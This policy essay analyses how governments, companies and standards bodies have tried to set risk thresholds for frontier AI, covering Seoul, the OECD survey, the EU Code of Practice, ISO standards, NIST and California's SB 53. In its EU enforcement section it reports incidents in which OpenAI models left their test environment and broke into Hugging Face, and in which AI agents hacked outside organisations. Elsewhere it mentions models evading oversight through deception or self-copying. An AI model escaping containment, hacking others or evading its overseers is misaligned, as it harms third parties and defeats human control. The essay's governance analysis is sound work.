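The guidance's most demanding passage says a threshold should come with "specific, testable observations", so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks, which is close to an example in the guidance. Two observers could read the same test results and disagree about whether the increase was significant. They would probably agree if the company instead promised not to release a model that can break into three of ten named practice networks without help. They could still be wrong about the danger, since real networks may be easier or harder to attack than the practice ones.

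DSIT expected this problem. According to the guidance, a fixed set of tests is unlikely to detect every risk reliably, so assessors may also consider expert forecasts, unexpected results and information from other companies. That is sensible, but it makes agreement harder because observers may weigh each extra kind of evidence differently.

The guidance also suggests that companies publish their thresholds and consult the government when setting them, since much of the harm could fall on people outside the company. A company would inform the government when a model met a threshold, and again before release, after assessing the residual risk. The guidance gives no number for how much residual risk to accept, only an example from other industries, "as low as reasonably practicable".

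None of this was binding. The government said it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies".

### Two promises in Seoul

Companies and governments each made a promise at the Seoul summit. On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories.

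Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", according to AGORA's text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It also promised to publish the thresholds in a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below a threshold.

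The governments made their promise a day later in a ministerial statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The signatories included the United States, the UK, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, Kenya and Nigeria. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

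The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described the Seoul statement as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". That goes further than the statement, which never calls the thresholds shared. The statement expressed an ambition to develop proposals "for consideration", which a government could have fulfilled by circulating a discussion paper.

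The two promises also concerned different kinds of threshold. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would set those "where risks become severe". The countries' thresholds would determine which models needed safeguards, but not how good the safeguards must be. Suppose all 27 countries agreed that a model able to help novices make chemical weapons posed a severe risk. One company might release such a model with filters that stopped 99% of dangerous requests, while another might insist on 99.99%. Both would have respected the governments' threshold, although the first company's filters would let through 100 times as many dangerous requests. So even if the governments had kept their promise in full, companies would still have set their own limits on residual risk.

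A shared threshold could nevertheless have influenced company policies. The companies had agreed that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that their home governments had joined, and that they would take input from those governments "as appropriate". An American company would have found it awkward to ignore a threshold that the US government had helped to write. Zhipu would have had less reason to follow it, because China was not a signatory.

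The ministers gave two examples of AI abilities that could pose severe risks. A model could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers did not list cyberattacks, which most company frameworks cover.

### The OECD's survey of experts

The OECD began collecting views on thresholds two months after Seoul. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report the results of an expert survey and a public consultation, which both closed in October 2024. They invited 379 experts, mostly from the OECD's AI network, and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The consultation had six open questions and 45 participants, at least three of whom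 also took the survey.

| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be the same across countries | 1.14 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
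| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts clearly rejected the existing arrangement of each company setting its own thresholds. They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people most at risk. On average, they were neutral about having governments set outer limits and companies fill in the details, although this is fairly close to the approach envisaged in Seoul. That average could mean that most experts were indifferent, or that support and opposition balanced out.

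Their answers varied most on whether any threshold should use training compute, though they agreed that compute should not be the only test of whether a model's risk is unacceptable (1.20). They also did not clearly prefer one way of deciding how much risk is tolerable. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6. Many thought that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82).

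Private-sector respondents differed from the rest on some of the questions that matter most for a common standard. Koessler and colleagues' idea of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds scored −0.08 among private-sector respondents and 0.70 among the others. Requiring companies to tell an independent public body when a model exceeded a capability threshold scored 0.50 among private-sector respondents and 1.33 among the others. Only about 25 people from the private sector finished the survey, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But both measures would give outsiders more grounds to challenge a company's decisions, so it is not surprising that private-sector respondents liked them less.

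The experts were also neutral on average (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release. Schuett and colleagues say this is mainly because current risk estimates are unreliable. On average, the experts did want risk thresholds to inform release decisions (1.22) and companies to examine a model further if it exceeded one (1.49). US nuclear regulators use their safety goals in much the same way.

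Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and that its wording may have implied that they are. Some participants raised doubts about thresholds anyway. The survey also asked how to set thresholds rather than where, so it could not produce the proposals ministers had wanted. The results appeared in August 2025, six months after the French summit.

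### The Paris summit and afterwards

Companies kept their Seoul commitments better than governments did. By March 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and four companies had joined the original 16 signatories. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had urged governments to go further in Paris by agreeing that the world needed standard thresholds and committing each country to help develop them.

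France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and concentrated on innovation and investment instead. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that companies presented their safety frameworks offsite, in hotels around Paris. The United States and the UK did not support the final statement, according to eTrade for all. Transformer's commentary *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* concluded that the summit had ignored the Seoul promises "entirely".

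The UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD did hold a session on thresholds there. People from the nuclear and aviation industries met staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum and the EU's AI Office. The OECD's account includes a warning against applying one standard to every field, since cybercrime is well documented while the risks from autonomous AI are much newer. Participants also worried about groupthink, because developers' frameworks concentrate on the same few dangers.

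The session left open the organisers' main questions, which were how to measure each type of threshold, how to stop companies from gaming the measurements, and what should happen after a model crosses a threshold. The organisers invited researchers to send ideas to DSIT. Governments would have needed answers to all three questions before proposing a threshold that anyone could apply.

Governments do not appear to have published a shared threshold by December 2026. Even Britain, which co-chaired the Seoul summit, seems to have none of its own. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, the first being "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds".

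Seoul also led to an international network of government AI institutes, which ten countries and the EU said they wanted to build. Their statement of intent mentions exchanging or jointly creating tests, data sets and "associated criteria", and promoting international standards. When the agreement was announced, the UK government said that companies would take input from AI safety institutes in setting thresholds. Such a network could help two countries run the same biology test in the same way and get comparable scores, but its founding text does not give it the job of deciding what score means a model is too dangerous.

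### What the AI Security Institute could contribute

The Institute probably has more of the necessary expertise than most public bodies. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), said in October that the Institute had over a hundred technical experts. That compares with 36 staff in the European Commission's evaluation unit. Narayan also said that the Institute would help shape international understanding of technical standards.

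It also has access to models that outsiders rarely see. In May 2026 a minister told the Commons that the Institute was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they released models, including Anthropic over Mythos, according to Westminster Brief. If the Institute ran one test on every developer's model, with the same tools and the same number of attempts, the scores would be much easier to compare than the ones developers publish now.

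Links with security agencies could also supply a missing estimate of how many people would try to misuse a model. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes joint work between the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre on responding to incidents involving AI agents. That work is not about thresholds, but the same relationship could give the Institute better information about attackers than a company has. However, a threshold that relied on secret intelligence might be hard to publish, and outsiders could not check it.

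The Institute cannot require anything of a developer. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee report that identified the ten gaps, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the Institute and a company disagree about safety. If the Institute found that a model had crossed a threshold and the developer denied it, the developer could release the model anyway. It could also refuse to share its next model, which gives the Institute a reason to avoid confrontation.

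Legal powers would only partly help, because most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British law might keep a company's service off the UK market, but it would do little about a model whose weights anyone could download.

The Institute also has no mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says this decision must rest with the government, which answers to Parliament. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper from the Tony Blair Institute, argued that the government's Institute should be independent by law but should not become a regulator, because regulating companies would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. The paper also recommended keeping most details of thresholds out of primary legislation, so that expert bodies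 and regulators could update them as the technology changed.

That advice suits tests, which need frequent revision, better than it suits the tolerable level of risk, which can stay fixed for years. If Parliament delegated both, officials could set the tolerable level of risk, a choice the committee wants ministers to answer for.

### The stalled UK legislation

In September 2024 the government was drafting an AI bill. The Tony Blair Institute cited media reports that the bill would make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body. Such a law could have forced companies to keep their promises, but each company would still have chosen its own thresholds unless the law also set common limits.

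More than two years later, the UK still has no law on frontier AI safety. In a Lords debate in January 2026, one speaker complained that companies were left "in a state of flux" while having to prepare for potentially heavy-handed measures (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Disputes also continue outside the government over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

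Four days after Breese's report, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The measures announced that day mostly concerned cyber defence and preparing for incidents. The government said it would consider using the regime under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Such reports could eventually provide some of the data that risk estimates lack, but they would not set a limit. Narayan also told developers not to release a system if they could not "adequately control the risks", and left them to decide what was adequate.

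DSIT appears to no longer exist after a government reorganisation. Narayan's speech came from the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so any proposal for DSIT to set thresholds would now need to name a successor.

The Commons committee wants the government to fill all ten gaps, and suggests combining targeted laws with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It has also asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. China belongs to the G20, so the talks would include the most important government missing from the Seoul ministerial statement.

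## The EU Code of Practice and the formal standards bodies

Unlike Britain, the EU has a law that covers frontier AI, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. Article 55 sets out duties for providers of models with systemic risk but does not specify how much risk may remain once they have met those duties. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how companies should decide this. Formal standards may eventually replace the Code, but neither has yet produced a common threshold.

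### From the AI Act to the Code

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk in a separate chapter on safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A company that does not sign must show compliance another way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

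Even if a company signs the Code and follows it, that is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A formal European standard would carry more legal weight. Article 55 lets companies rely on the Code until there is a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. The duties applied from August 2025, a year before the Office's enforcement powers began (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

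### How a signatory decides that a risk is acceptable

A signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, much like the frontier safety frameworks that many companies already had, and apply it to each model before release. The first step is to identify the risks. Every signatory has to consider four of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
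- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

It must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights, and describe scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm.

The company then tests the model, gathers other evidence such as records of past incidents, and builds a risk model. It must estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but may do so in words. The Code's examples range from a label such as "moderate" to a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros.

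Next, the company defines its risk tiers, which are mostly capability thresholds. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. A company may also add risk estimates or evidence of how a model tends to behave. This resembles the approach of Koessler and colleagues, one of whom, Markus Anderljung, vice-chaired one of the Code's working groups. But the Code lets a company skip their first step, which is to state how much risk is tolerable.

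The company must instead justify its tiers by explaining how they keep each risk, and the model's overall risk, acceptable. The overall judgement makes it harder for a company to split its risks into small parts and accept each one separately. However, it covers only one model at a time, so ten companies could each accept a small risk without anyone deciding whether the total was tolerable.

When the company applies the tiers, it must leave a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may not have drawn out its full ability, and people may find ways around the safeguards. The Code says the margin must be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size.

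Suppose two companies both set a tier at a score of 60% on the same test of laboratory troubleshooting. One expects that better prompts could add ten points and new tools another five, so it acts when a model scores 45%. The other allows for only five points in total and acts at 55%. A model that scores 50% would need stronger safeguards at the first company but not at the second.

Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is, the company may continue to develop, release or use the model. If not, the company must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

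The Code leaves each company to define acceptable risk, but it is much more precise on other subjects. Its security rules describe one attacker that every signatory must defend against, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. If a model causes a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must report it within five days of learning that the model was involved.

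They also let companies use existing models as a baseline. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, the company has fewer duties. For example, it need not give outside evaluators free access after release. Any model released before the Code was published can serve as a reference, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The company must know the reference model well, which will usually rule out a competitor's model unless its weights are public. This should limit the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described. Security is an exception, because a company need not protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

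### What the AI Office can challenge

Signatories give the AI Office far more information than they usually publish. They must provide the full framework within five business days of approving it, and a Model Report by the time they release a model. The report explains in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. It also contains all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office may let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter one immediately.

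The table shows which choices the Code leaves to the company. The last column lists objections that the Code's wording seems to support, although the AI Office does not appear to have published a decision on any of them.

| Step | What the Code requires | What the company chooses | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Four compulsory risks and a search for others | Which other risks to include | The company missed a foreseeable risk |
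| Estimating risk | Probability and severity, using state-of-the-art methods | The method, and whether to use numbers | The method is out of date |
| Setting tiers | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | How many there are and where they lie | Nobody could measure whether a model has reached the tier |
| Safety margin | An allowance for three kinds of uncertainty | Its size | The company tested the model with weak prompts and made no allowance for this |
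| Accepting the risk | A justification for each risk and for the total | The level of risk it accepts | The evidence does not support the justification |
| Safeguards | Protection that withstands deliberate attempts to defeat it | Which safeguards to use | Testers can easily get round them |

The AI Office could object more easily to a company's reasoning than to the level of risk it accepts. If a company accepted a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and showed convincingly that its model stayed below 1%, the AI Office could call the tier inappropriate but would have no official figure to compare it with. Comparison with other companies may not help much either. The Code defines best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as best, so a weakness they all shared could pass as best practice. The Code often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best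 practice, but this describes the quality of a method, not a level of risk.

The AI Act also lets the Commission act without relying on the company's tiers. Under Article 93, it can require a company to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation of the model raises "serious and substantiated concern". This is a kind of public threshold, though it is even less specific than most companies' thresholds.

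Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare. Companies decide what "safe" means, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose that these are decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

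The point about comparison is sound, but the claim about disclosure is too strong for signatories. They must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. However, they need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. A taxonomy would therefore help outsiders more than the AI Office, but it would not give either of them a common limit.

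The AI Office could make the tiers more alike without changing the law, because the Code says that its chapter must be read in line with any AI Office guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) already interprets the rules on who within a company is responsible for risk, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. A similar document on risk acceptance could recommend a minimum safety margin or a shared definition of "significant" help. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

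### Signatories and enforcement in late 2026

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was the only member of the Frontier Model Forum that had not signed, and no major Chinese developer had signed either. The Act still applies to Meta and the Chinese developers if they offer models in the EU, but they have not promised to define tiers.

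A company can produce the required document without making its models safe enough. METR (2025) published a template framework based mainly on the Code, including a section on risk tiers. METR said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels, and that the template might not fully comply with the Code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, wrote that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

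The first major test of the EU's AI rules concerns incidents rather than thresholds. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

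Whether the Act applies to models still in testing matters for thresholds because a model can do harm before release. Signatories to the Code promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. If the Act does not apply during testing, the Commission might be unable to enforce that promise until a company puts the model on the market.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). None of the reported questions were about where the companies had set their tiers.

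Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has only a small evaluation unit, so it could probably examine a few models closely but would struggle to repeat every company's tests.

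The EU may get closer access to AI companies. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside them, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to advise on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The AI Office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be.

### What formal standards require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. These bodies nominate experts, who draft a standard in committee. The national bodies comment and vote, and the committee revises the text before a final vote. An ISO standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. The process usually takes about three years.

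CEN and CENELEC, the European equivalents, work in a similar way but also write harmonised standards for the Commission. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's request did not cover general-purpose models, so the standards would not have included thresholds for frontier AI even if they had been finished on time.

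Current standards require an organisation to have risk criteria but leave it to choose them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with the main international standards on risk. One of those standards, ISO/IEC 23894, applies ISO's general risk management standard, ISO 31000, to AI. It says an organisation should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to keep its measurements consistent and how to treat combinations of risks, but it does not say what result would be acceptable. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, states that it requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify a level.

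Two AI companies could therefore both follow ISO/IEC 23894 even if one tolerated a catastrophe once in 100 years and the other once in 100,000 years. An auditor could confirm that each company had criteria and applied them consistently, but could not use the standard to conclude that the first company tolerated too much risk.

The standards define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which could include a threat to a company's profits. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The medical definition suits a public threshold better because it concerns harm to people, regardless of the company's objectives.

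Ziosi and colleagues observe that standards in several high-risk industries tend to rely on numerical limits, and give aviation as an example. But regulators set aviation's limit, so the example is better evidence that a public authority can set a number than that a consensus standards body will.

### The Oxford proposals for common tiers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, brought experts together in 2025 to work on both problems. In June, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reported on a meeting about how developers might share a set of risk tiers. In October, Ziosi and colleagues published the comparison of company frameworks and formal standards.

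Caputo and colleagues want tiers based on expected harm, with the responses to each tier decided in advance. They recommend numerical estimates where possible. If the errors would be too large, they recommend that a company use scenarios, with the full scenario as the highest tier and partial versions as lower ones. They would base tiers on capabilities only for risks that neither method can handle.

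The Code nearly reverses this order, since it makes capabilities compulsory for its four main risks and numerical estimates optional. Caputo and colleagues argue that capability tests can miss dangers when a model's abilities are uneven, do not show how much harm would follow if safeguards failed, and give only a minimum estimate of what a model can do. They also concede that nobody can yet estimate some risks well, such as the severity of losing control of a model. The Code's order is more practical for now, but theirs is a better guide to what research should aim for.

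They suggest starting with cybersecurity. The field has established risk management methods, organisations already report many attacks, and minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones, giving assessors data. There is far less evidence of this kind for biological weapons. Common numerical tiers may therefore be possible for cyberattacks years before they are for biology.

The memo also recommends larger safety margins for less reliable measurements and more dangerous tiers. In the earlier example, both companies would have to base their margins on the known error of the troubleshooting test, which should bring their decisions closer together. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would supply information that companies lack about attackers.

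The memo does not settle how a risk tier should determine the safeguards required. A company could be given a risk budget and choose any combination of safeguards that brought the risk below a limit, or a regulator could require particular safeguards at each tier, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues say the choice is partly political, and that fixed requirements might be better while the science is immature or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk.

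A risk budget is useful only if the risk estimates are accurate. Suppose a model carries a risk of 10^-3 a year, the limit is 10^-4, and a company adds three safeguards that each stop 60% of attempts at misuse. If the safeguards fail independently, 6.4% of attempts get through and the risk falls to 6.4 × 10^-5, which is below the limit. If anyone who defeats one safeguard can defeat the others, 40% get through and the risk is 4 × 10^-4, four times the limit. Requiring particular safeguards avoids this calculation, but the regulator then has to keep its list of safeguards up to date.

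Participants also debated whether a model's benefits should count in its favour. According to the memo, large benefits might justify some extra risk, but benefits are too hard to measure for now and common tiers should concentrate on harm. Participants agreed more about who should decide. They thought the current mix of companies, governments and outside evaluators was probably not the best. The memo says that governments and public deliberation should determine how much risk society accepts, but it does not specify which institution should do this.

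In the more modest October memo, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a future standard require companies to justify their thresholds, connect them to likelihood and severity, and make the tiers for different risks comparable. Companies should also assess risk before and after adding safeguards, and explain how they judge the remaining risk. The standard could also adopt practices that companies have already developed, such as quick tests that trigger a deeper evaluation when a model shows early signs of danger.

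Risk standards usually begin with a product's intended use, which makes them difficult to apply to general-purpose models. A medical device has a specific purpose, but the same model may write software for one customer and answer chemistry questions for another. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that companies monitor how customers use a model after release. That would improve later assessments, but a company won't have the data when it decides whether to release the model.

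The two memos would standardise different things. If companies adopted everything in the October memo, outsiders could compare their thresholds more easily, but the thresholds could still differ. The June memo's common tiers would also require agreement on where each tier begins. Both memos resemble the Code in places, partly because the same people worked on them. Marta Ziosi, for example, was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of wider agreement.

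### Whether formal standards are too slow

The usual objection to consensus standards is that AI changes faster than committees can write them. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO reviews its standards every five years and the IEC's reviews can be three to twelve years apart. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. A standard that named particular biology tests in 2023 would probably have been useless by 2026, when Anthropic's models passed most of the quick ones.

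However, a standard could leave the tests to a separate list that experts update every few months. The standard itself would fix the harm to consider, the rule for calculating a safety margin and the evidence a company must keep. ISO and IEC already allow a standard to cite another document without a date, in which case the latest edition applies. The Code similarly requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations without listing them, but each company interprets that phrase for itself, and a shared list would leave much less room for interpretation.

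This seems a good answer to the objection about speed, but it gives a lot of power to whoever maintains the list. Suppose a model reaches a tier under the standard when it passes the current biology test. If the experts raise the pass mark from 50% to 70%, a model that scored 60% drops below the tier, even though the standard has not changed. The experts might have a good technical reason, such as evidence that novices helped by models scoring 60% still fail in the laboratory, or they might have given in to pressure from developers. The standard would need to specify what the pass mark represents, such as a given increase in a novice's chance of success, so that others could check whether a revised mark still represented the same thing.

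Under EU law, the Commission checks a harmonised standard before companies gain the legal presumption that they comply. If the tests could change afterwards without another check, the maintainers of the list could alter what the law requires in practice. But requiring the Commission's approval for every change would sacrifice much of the speed. The AI Office could maintain the list itself, putting updates under a public authority, but it would need enough specialists to keep up with the companies whose models it was testing.

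ISO/IEC 23894 lacks a threshold mainly because the standards are designed to let each organisation set its own tolerable level of risk. A faster committee that kept this approach would still produce a standard without a limit. A three-year drafting process would also be fast enough to set a threshold, because a tolerable level of risk can stay the same for decades, as it has in aviation.

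## NIST, US law and the proposal for a federal hazard scale

Several US states have legislated on frontier AI ahead of Congress, and federal guidance comes mainly from NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards, but it isn't a regulator, so it cannot license a product, fine a company or order a model off the market. For example, NIST sells water samples with a certified lead content that laboratories use to check their instruments, but the Environmental Protection Agency decides how much lead drinking water may contain.

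A NIST document can still become binding if somebody with legal authority requires people to follow it. Federal agencies must use NIST's encryption standards, for example, and a 2017 executive order made its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework compulsory for them. NIST could therefore write AI thresholds for Congress or the president to make binding, but somebody would still have to choose the tolerable level of risk.

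### The centre that tests AI models

NIST's AI centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it now calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI, in its documents.

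The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That duty would make it an awkward partner in setting the shared international thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul.

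Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, and in 2026 the centre assessed two such Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model. It has slightly more leverage over models the government buys, because NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement.

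The centre's independence is in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre six months earlier. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). According to another version of the story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST published a new draft from the centre sixteen days later.

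### What NIST's guidance leaves to developers

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations of any size that build or use AI. Under the framework, they should establish who is responsible for risk, identify the risks of a given use, measure them and decide how to respond. But the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". According to NIST, tolerance depends on the application, and companies, industries, communities or policymakers may influence it. Where no tolerance exists for a sector or use, the organisation should define a reasonable one itself.

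The framework includes one general stopping rule. If a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, for instance because catastrophic risks are present, the organisation should stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage those risks. Since the organisation usually decides what is unacceptable, this is close to what companies already promise in their own frontier safety frameworks. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, which would not change who decides how much risk is acceptable.

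A later document, AI 800-1, covers the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. NIST asked developers to work out who might misuse a model and how, to estimate its abilities before training, based on comparisons with existing models, and to plan how they would keep the risk within limits they had chosen. They should then test the model, protect its weights, put safeguards in place before release and watch for misuse afterwards. The document resembles DSIT's 2023 guidance, and neither sets a limit on risk.

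NIST issued the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. It does not appear to have published a final version by December 2026.

Since then the centre has concentrated on measurement. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on another draft, AI 800-2, by March 2026, and acknowledged that consistent practices for evaluating AI "are only beginning to emerge". NIST argues in a companion document, AI 800-3, that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse results. This matters for thresholds because a model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly could plausibly have a true success rate of anywhere from about 50% to 70% on questions of that kind. This test alone could not settle whether the model had crossed a threshold of 65%.

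The November draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is more directly relevant to biological and cyber thresholds. It covers practices for measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives a person, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum all describe this help with words such as "significant" or "meaningful". If everyone measured uplift the same way, they could compare results even if they disagreed about how much was too much. NIST is well suited to developing a shared method because the work requires expertise in measurement but no authority over companies.

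### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

State laws define the harm they aim to prevent more precisely than NIST's guidance does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways:

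- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

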